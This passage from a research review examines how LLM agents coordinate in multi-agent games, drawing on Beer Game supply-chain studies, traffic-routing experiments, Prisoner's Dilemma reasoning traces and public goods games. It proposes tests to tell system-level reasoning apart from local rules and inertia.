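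With separate adapters, accuracy could also fall later in training. The three voters shared one adapter, which received three updates for every training step. After its peak, its answers became more random. Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline. How well separate training seems to work therefore depends partly on when the researchers stop it. Each of the 36 combinations had only one training run, so the study does not show how much the results vary with the random seed.

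Zeng and colleagues also trained a single model to solve problems alone, then placed it in every role of a team that had not trained together. These teams did as well as or better than teams trained together, except when one agent repeatedly checked and returned another's work. A similar control for the Beer Game would be to train Qwen as one firm among partners that follow fixed rules, then use copies of it for all four firms. If the chain became just as steady, the improvement would come from each firm managing its stock better rather than from learning to coordinate.

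Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, changed the reward while two agents shared one model. A searcher collects documents, and a generator answers a question from them. The researchers compared three rewards for the searcher on Qwen3-8B:

- a system-level reward for a correct final answer;
- a local reward for finding documents that contain the answer;
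- a combined reward for finding such documents, provided that the generator also accepts them as sufficient.

The combined reward gave the best results. The searcher improved slowly with the system-level reward because it lost reward whenever the generator misused good documents. It improved quickly with the local reward, but the generator hardly got better at using the searcher's documents. A wider reward is therefore not always better, even when two agents share a goal. In a supply chain, a similar compromise might count a firm's own costs and its immediate supplier's, which would include the wholesaler's loss in the earlier example without adding noise from the whole chain.

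Park and colleagues also compared a shared adapter with one for each role. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate ones overtook it later. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the separate adapters learned faster from the beginning. Zeng and colleagues report that in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), an earlier comparison of shared and role-specific policies, the better choice also varied with the task and model size. If separate models generally need longer to catch up, a short training run could make them look worse than they are, and this may have happened with Long and colleagues' four models.

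### Other models, partners and supply chains

Long and colleagues trained only Qwen-3 4B, which already had the lowest and most consistent costs of the models they tested in the 25-week game. Their results do not show whether the same training would work for a model like Llama 4 Maverick, whose costs without training were much higher and more variable.

The trained model also played only with copies of itself. It may rely on partners whose orders are as steady as its own, and it could respond badly to a person or another model that suddenly doubles an order. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, which predates the use of language models in this game, notes that no optimal policy is known for a firm whose partners act irrationally. It trains a neural network to choose orders for such a firm and proposes transfer learning, which reuses what the network has learned in one setting to speed up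 training in another.

Yang and colleagues' version of the game would offer a simple test with different partners, since fixed equations run every firm except the retailer. It would also test a different demand pattern, because customer demand quadruples from 100 to 400 units in week 2, while demand in Long and colleagues' game only doubles.

A model trained in 25-week games could learn to let its stock run down in the last weeks, which saves money because stock left over at the end has no value. The prompt gives the week number, so the model could learn when to start. In a 50-week game, the same habit would cause shortages halfway through. Running the trained model for 50 weeks and checking its orders around week 25 would show whether it has this habit, without any new training.

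Changes to the chain itself would be a harder test. In Amar's game, where firms lose the sales they cannot fill and a fire can stop the supplier, untrained models met at least 94% of customer demand in every run. But in five of six combinations of model and condition, the chain as a whole scored lower than chains run by simple scripted policies. A test of a trained model in such a chain would need to measure the results of all four firms, because the retailer can serve customers well while the firms supplying it do badly. Joo and colleagues' chain, where a typhoon may close the port, would add a warning that may be false. A model trained only on changes in demand would have no practice in judging how far to trust that warning.

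## Whether models reason about the whole system

A trained model that orders steadily in the Beer Game may have learned how the supply chain works, or only an ordering rule that happens to suit that chain. The same uncertainty applies to any group of agents whose choices become stable. Resolving it requires distinguishing three abilities that people often treat as one: describing the system, predicting how others will respond, and using that prediction to choose.

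### Describing, predicting and using a prediction

An agent can describe a system if it knows how the rules turn actions into results. An experimenter can test this knowledge with questions with definite answers, such as when a case ordered in week 9 will arrive if the order takes one week and delivery takes two.

The agent should predict the other players' choices before each round, and do so more accurately than a simple guess, such as that everyone will repeat their last action. It also has to predict how the others would react to an action it has not yet taken.

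System-level reasoning requires an agent to predict correctly, choose well, and base its choice on its prediction. An agent fails if it predicts correctly but chooses badly, or if it would have made the same good choice whatever it expected. To test whether an agent uses its predictions, an experimenter has to change the prediction, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes in the right direction.

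Good group results do not show that agents reason about the whole system. In Amar's supply chain, a scripted policy that ordered exactly what its customer had just ordered met all customer demand. In runs without the fire, its orders varied no more than that demand did, even though the policy predicts nothing. When the language models in the same game explained their orders, they correctly described an important part of the system, their stock and incoming shipments, but they still ordered in bursts. Poor group results do not prove ignorance either, since an agent may foresee the harm and have no reason to avoid it.

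Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured how well models act on their predictions of an opponent's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played two-action games against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a simple predictor, or probe, to estimate that probability from the model's internal state just before it chose. In about 95% of games, the best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play.

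A predictor trained only on the visible history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe does not prove that the models had worked out a forecast. But the models clearly had enough information to play better and did not use it. Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt changed their choices a great deal without reliably raising their payoffs.

The models also became worse at learning as the games went on. By round 10, the agreement between changes in the probe's estimates and Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. This happened even though the opponents never reacted to the model's choices, which makes them the easiest kind to predict. Kang's convergence theorem assumes Bayesian updating, so it may not describe these models in long games.

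### Levels of reasoning in a supply chain

In their April 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues set out to vary how deeply agents reason. They define a "shallow" agent as one that reacts to its own stock and the latest order, and a "deep" agent as one that anticipates how the rest of the chain will respond. They used different models for the two levels rather than different instructions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were the shallow agents, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 were the deep ones. Each team played 32 runs of 20 periods.

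| Team of four | Total cost, own stock visible | Total cost, all stocks visible | Median order variance, own stock visible | Median order variance, all stocks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (shallow) | 751 | 585 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (deep) | 487 | 407 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (shallow) | 642 | 586 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 (deep) | 567 | 412 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

The deep teams had lower costs and steadier orders in every comparison, but nobody verified that they reasoned more deeply about the supply chain. Jiang and colleagues justify the levels by citing the models' scores on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, and their lower costs and order variance in this same game. Using the game results both to assign the levels and to show their effect is circular. A version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases in the Beer Game that Long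 and colleagues ran, so a "deep" model can fail at something much simpler than anticipating what a supplier will do.

The growth of order swings along the chain is more informative than their size. Order variance increased up the chain by 82% with DeepSeek-V3, 80% with DeepSeek-R1, and 74% with each GPT model. This growth should have been smaller if the deep agents had understood how their orders disturb their suppliers and acted on that understanding.

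Jiang and colleagues also placed one deep agent among three shallow ones. The deep agent lowered its own cost as wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, but raised the chain's total cost above that of a team of four shallow agents. It helped the chain only as retailer, and only moderately. Jiang and colleagues attribute the harm to self-interest combined with a narrow view of the system.

The prompts make it hard to tell these apart. Each agent's instruction was to minimize "the cost", without specifying whose. When all stocks were visible, the instructions also included making globally optimal decisions, so the agents received a new goal along with the new information. Testing full visibility with an instruction to minimize the agent's own cost, and no visibility with an instruction to minimize the chain's cost, would separate the effects of the information and the goal.

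### A free road that makes everyone slower

In a traffic network, the best route for one driver can differ from the best route for the group. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through such a network for 40 rounds at temperature 1.

Drivers travel from O to D through either L or R. On the route through L, each driver loses 10 points for every driver on the road from O to L, then a fixed 210 points on the road from L to D. The route through R has the same two losses in reverse order. If nine drivers take each route, everyone loses 90 + 210 = 300 points, and a driver who switches would lose 310.

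A second version adds a free road from L to R, so a driver can take both congested roads and avoid both flat charges. This replaces the 210 charge on either old route with one of at most 180, so it always saves at least 30. But if all 18 drivers do it, each pays 180 + 180 = 360, and the free road has made everyone worse off. This is known as the Braess paradox. The average cost would be lowest, at about 298, if only two to four drivers used the new road.

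Goodyear and colleagues described past rounds to the agents in eight ways by varying three features of the prompt. The prompt contained either the whole conversation so far or a short summary of each round. It gave either the agent's own route alone or the number of drivers on every route. It reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more the agent would have earned on the best route, given the other agents' choices. The table shows the average number of agents, out of 18, that took the new road; in equilibrium, all 18 would take it.

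| Information about past rounds | Whole conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoff, own route | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8. Summaries, regret and less information about others all moved the agents closer to equilibrium and, in this network, reduced switching.

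Playing close to equilibrium is poor evidence that agents reason about the whole system in this game, because the equilibrium is what results when every driver ignores the group. Agents that saw the whole conversation generally earned more in this network than those that saw summaries. This was probably because they overlooked the route that was best for them individually, rather than avoiding it for the group's sake, since one such agent wrote about avoiding congestion for itself. Agents that are told their regret can also learn to take the new road without understanding the network, because that road always has zero regret.

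The network without the free road is a better test, because the even split is good for each agent and for the group. With the whole conversation in the prompt, the less crowded route carried only about 15% of the agents in a typical round, or roughly three of 18, compared with about 40%, or seven, with summaries. Even with the whole conversation, each route averaged close to nine agents over the game, because the crowd moved back and forth. Summaries also reduced switching, as did showing agents only their own routes, but showing them regret did not do so consistently.

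The agents' reasoning suggests why more information could make things worse. One agent predicted that drivers would leave the expensive lower route for the upper one, then chose the upper route itself to follow them. The prediction was sensible, but it was a reason for the agent to stay where it was. Goodyear and colleagues noticed this kind of error informally, and the examples they print for each setting come from one agent in the last round of one run.

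### Forty commuters who settle

Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, reported much less fluctuation with 40 agents over 20 days. Route 1 took 20 minutes plus 3 for every driver on it, and route 2 took 40 minutes plus 1 for every driver. On the first day all 40 agents chose route 1, which is faster when empty, and each needed 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on route 1 and 25 on route 2. Both routes then took 65 minutes, and the split stayed the same.

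This is exactly the equilibrium, but the agents could have reached it by reacting only to the previous day's travel times, without predicting what the others would do. For example, if each day one driver left the slower route for every eight minutes of difference between the two routes the day before, Route 1 would carry 40 drivers on the first day, then about 28, 21, 18, 17 and 16. The agents' choice on the first day also suggests that none of them allowed for the others making the same choice.

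Liu and colleagues also prompted the agents to be reluctant to change routes, to make them more like human commuters. If all 40 agents had instead switched to whichever route was faster the day before, they would have kept switching back and forth together indefinitely. Once the routes take equal time, an agent that understands the equilibrium and one that dislikes change both keep the same route, so they can't be told apart by their choices on later days.

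A companion experiment shows how much the prompts contributed. Each day for 40 days, 40 agents chose when to leave home to drive on a single road with a bottleneck. Without the reminder that other drivers were adjusting too, agents left earlier and earlier to escape congestion but kept meeting it. Without the prompted reluctance to change, they overreacted to delays, and their departure times settled more slowly or not at all. Liu and colleagues did not repeat these tests in the route-choice game.

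### Whether stated reasoning tracks the decision

Researchers can tell from a model's written reasoning whether it considered the other players only if that reasoning determines its choice, rather than justifying it afterward. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined this question in November with one 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model played 250 Prisoner's Dilemma games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted opponents, and in each round it saw the previous ten.

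The researchers stopped the model's reasoning after every sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about which action it would take. They recorded the probability of each answer. The table compares these probabilities before and after the full reasoning.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before and after | Probability of the best action, before and after |
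|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Cooperates until the first defection | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

The reasoning clearly changed the answers. Against all five opponents, a model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its intended action did. The belief reached its final value 29% of the way through a typical reasoning trace against an opponent that always defected, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The intended action typically wasn't final until 98% of the way through.

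Tirapongprasert and colleagues also deleted single sentences from the model's reasoning and measured how its predictions of later words changed. Some deletions had large effects on later sentences about the opponent, so the reasoning is probably not just decoration, but the test did not measure whether a deletion changed the final action. A belief that changes before the action also may not cause it, because the same text could affect both at different speeds.

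The model's written reasoning also leaves out concepts that appear in words decoded from its intermediate layers. By this measure, terms related to punishment were decoded but never written in 71% of rounds, and terms related to exploitation in 74%. The method records the 20 most likely words at every position in a long text, so some matches could arise by chance. But the rates varied with the opponent, which chance alone would not explain.

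The random opponent is another case in which a good choice is not evidence of a good prediction. The model identified this opponent only 26% of the time but usually defected, which is the best reply to any opponent that does not react to the model's moves.

Tit-for-tat does react to the model's moves, and reasoning made the model play worse against it. In 95% of the rounds that ended with the model misidentifying the opponent's strategy, it had earlier identified the strategy correctly and then abandoned that answer. The model's own defections had led the opponent to defect, but the model did not account for this. After a run of mutual defection, it concluded that the opponent always defects.

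That conclusion can be reasonable from ten rounds alone, since both opponents would produce the same history. But the model could have tested it by cooperating for two rounds. The prompt stated that the game continues with probability 70%. Under that condition, restoring cooperation with tit-for-tat earns about 3.7 points more than continued defection, while cooperating for two rounds with an opponent that never responds loses an expected 1.7 points. The test therefore raises the model's expected score if it assigns a probability of at least 32% to the opponent playing tit-for-tat. An agent that considers only the best reply to its current belief would never try this test.

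### Caring about the group and understanding it

An agent that predicts well may still harm the group if it values only its own points, and one that wants to help may not know how. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) came closest to varying only the motive. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three 20-round games, first in words and then as code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, using four synonyms for each. The programs then played in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 samples for each mixture. Each program received the number of others that had cooperated, but not their identities.

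Selfishness does more damage in larger groups. The public goods game doubles each contribution and splits it equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. In Claude's and GPT's groups, welfare collapsed once the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. Welfare in Gemini's groups stayed high even when every strategy was selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated much more than the other models' did until the final round.

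In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who does not contribute keeps 1 extra point. The group's total is therefore highest when exactly half contribute. Strategies with the collective instruction contributed more often than the group needed, so groups made up entirely of them did worse than evenly mixed ones. If all 64 members of a group contribute, its total is 75% of the way from the worst possible to the best. If each member instead contributed independently with probability 0.65, the total would average about 92% of the way.

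In the third game, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, that regrows if most of them harvest lightly. If everyone does, the resource survives at any group size. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies achieved high welfare in groups of every size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but welfare reached only 50% in a group of 64, even though every member had the collective instruction.

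In standardized tests of the resource game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated 33% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. An instruction to care about the group is therefore not enough to ensure cooperation. Gemini may have misunderstood the resource, or the models may have interpreted the instruction differently. Asking each model to predict the stock after a given number of heavy harvests would help show whether the problem was motive or understanding.

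Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4: users with the collective attitude | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 4: welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Groups of 64: users with the collective attitude | 11% | 9% | 19% |
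| Groups of 64: welfare | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Some small groups consist entirely of cooperative strategies by chance, and their high earnings attract imitators. Groups of 64 are almost never entirely cooperative, and their selfish members earn more than the cooperative ones in the same group. Each population settled around a lasting mix of strategies, but in the large groups that mix was bad for nearly everyone.

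### Three explanations for stable play

Stable play could come from reasoning about the whole system, from a local rule that happens to suit the system, or from inertia. Inertia is enough to explain why the commuters' choices settled, because the researchers wrote it into the prompts. But it cannot explain how a supply chain adapts when demand doubles, since agents that repeated their last order would soon run out of stock.

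Jiang and colleagues tested a fixed policy that sets a firm's target stock from recent demand and subtracts the goods the firm already holds or has on the way. The policy showed no significant bullwhip, although it contains no model of the other firms. The shared model that Long and colleagues trained could have learned a similar local rule, since each copy received information only about its own firm. This is the simplest explanation for their result, but they did not test it against the alternatives.

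The evidence that models reason about the whole system is weaker. In their reasoning traces, models try to work out what an opponent is doing, but these attempts failed most clearly when the opponent was reacting to the model. In the minority game, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices were hard to distinguish from those of a rule that ignored the weaker agents.

A direct test would change the system after training without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model has learned to run a wholesaler when customers buy four cases a week and an order takes three weeks to arrive. If deliveries start to take two weeks longer, the wholesaler needs 20 cases on the way instead of 12. An agent that understands this orders eight extra cases in total and then returns to four a week. The table shows the behavior each explanation predicts for this change and two others.

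| Change after training | System-level reasoning | Local rule | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries take two weeks longer, and the prompt says so | Orders eight extra cases in total | Keeps its old target and runs short, or orders too much once stock falls | Keeps ordering four and runs short |
| Customers start buying eight cases a week | Adjusts | Adjusts | Keeps ordering four for too long |
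| The retailer orders 16 cases every fourth week instead of four every week | Recognizes the pattern and orders steadily | Overreacts to each large order and each gap | Keeps ordering four |

No single change is enough to show that a model reasons about the whole system. Inertia looks like good reasoning when the retailer changes its pattern, and so does a local rule when demand rises. Only an agent that handles all three changes well would be hard to explain in simpler terms. Researchers should also run the simpler policies in the same games, so that they can compare the model's orders with the orders those policies place.

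The version of the Beer Game that Yang and colleagues use would suit this test. Without retraining anything, an experimenter could change its one-week order delay, its two-week delivery delay or the equations that run the other firms. The new settings must be ones the model did not encounter in training, because a model trained on many delays could have learned a separate rule for each.

The experimenter should also ask the model to forecast the supplier's stock before each order, and in some runs replace that forecast with a different one. If the forecasts are accurate but replacing them doesn't change the orders, the model can predict the supplier's stock but isn't using its predictions to decide what to order.
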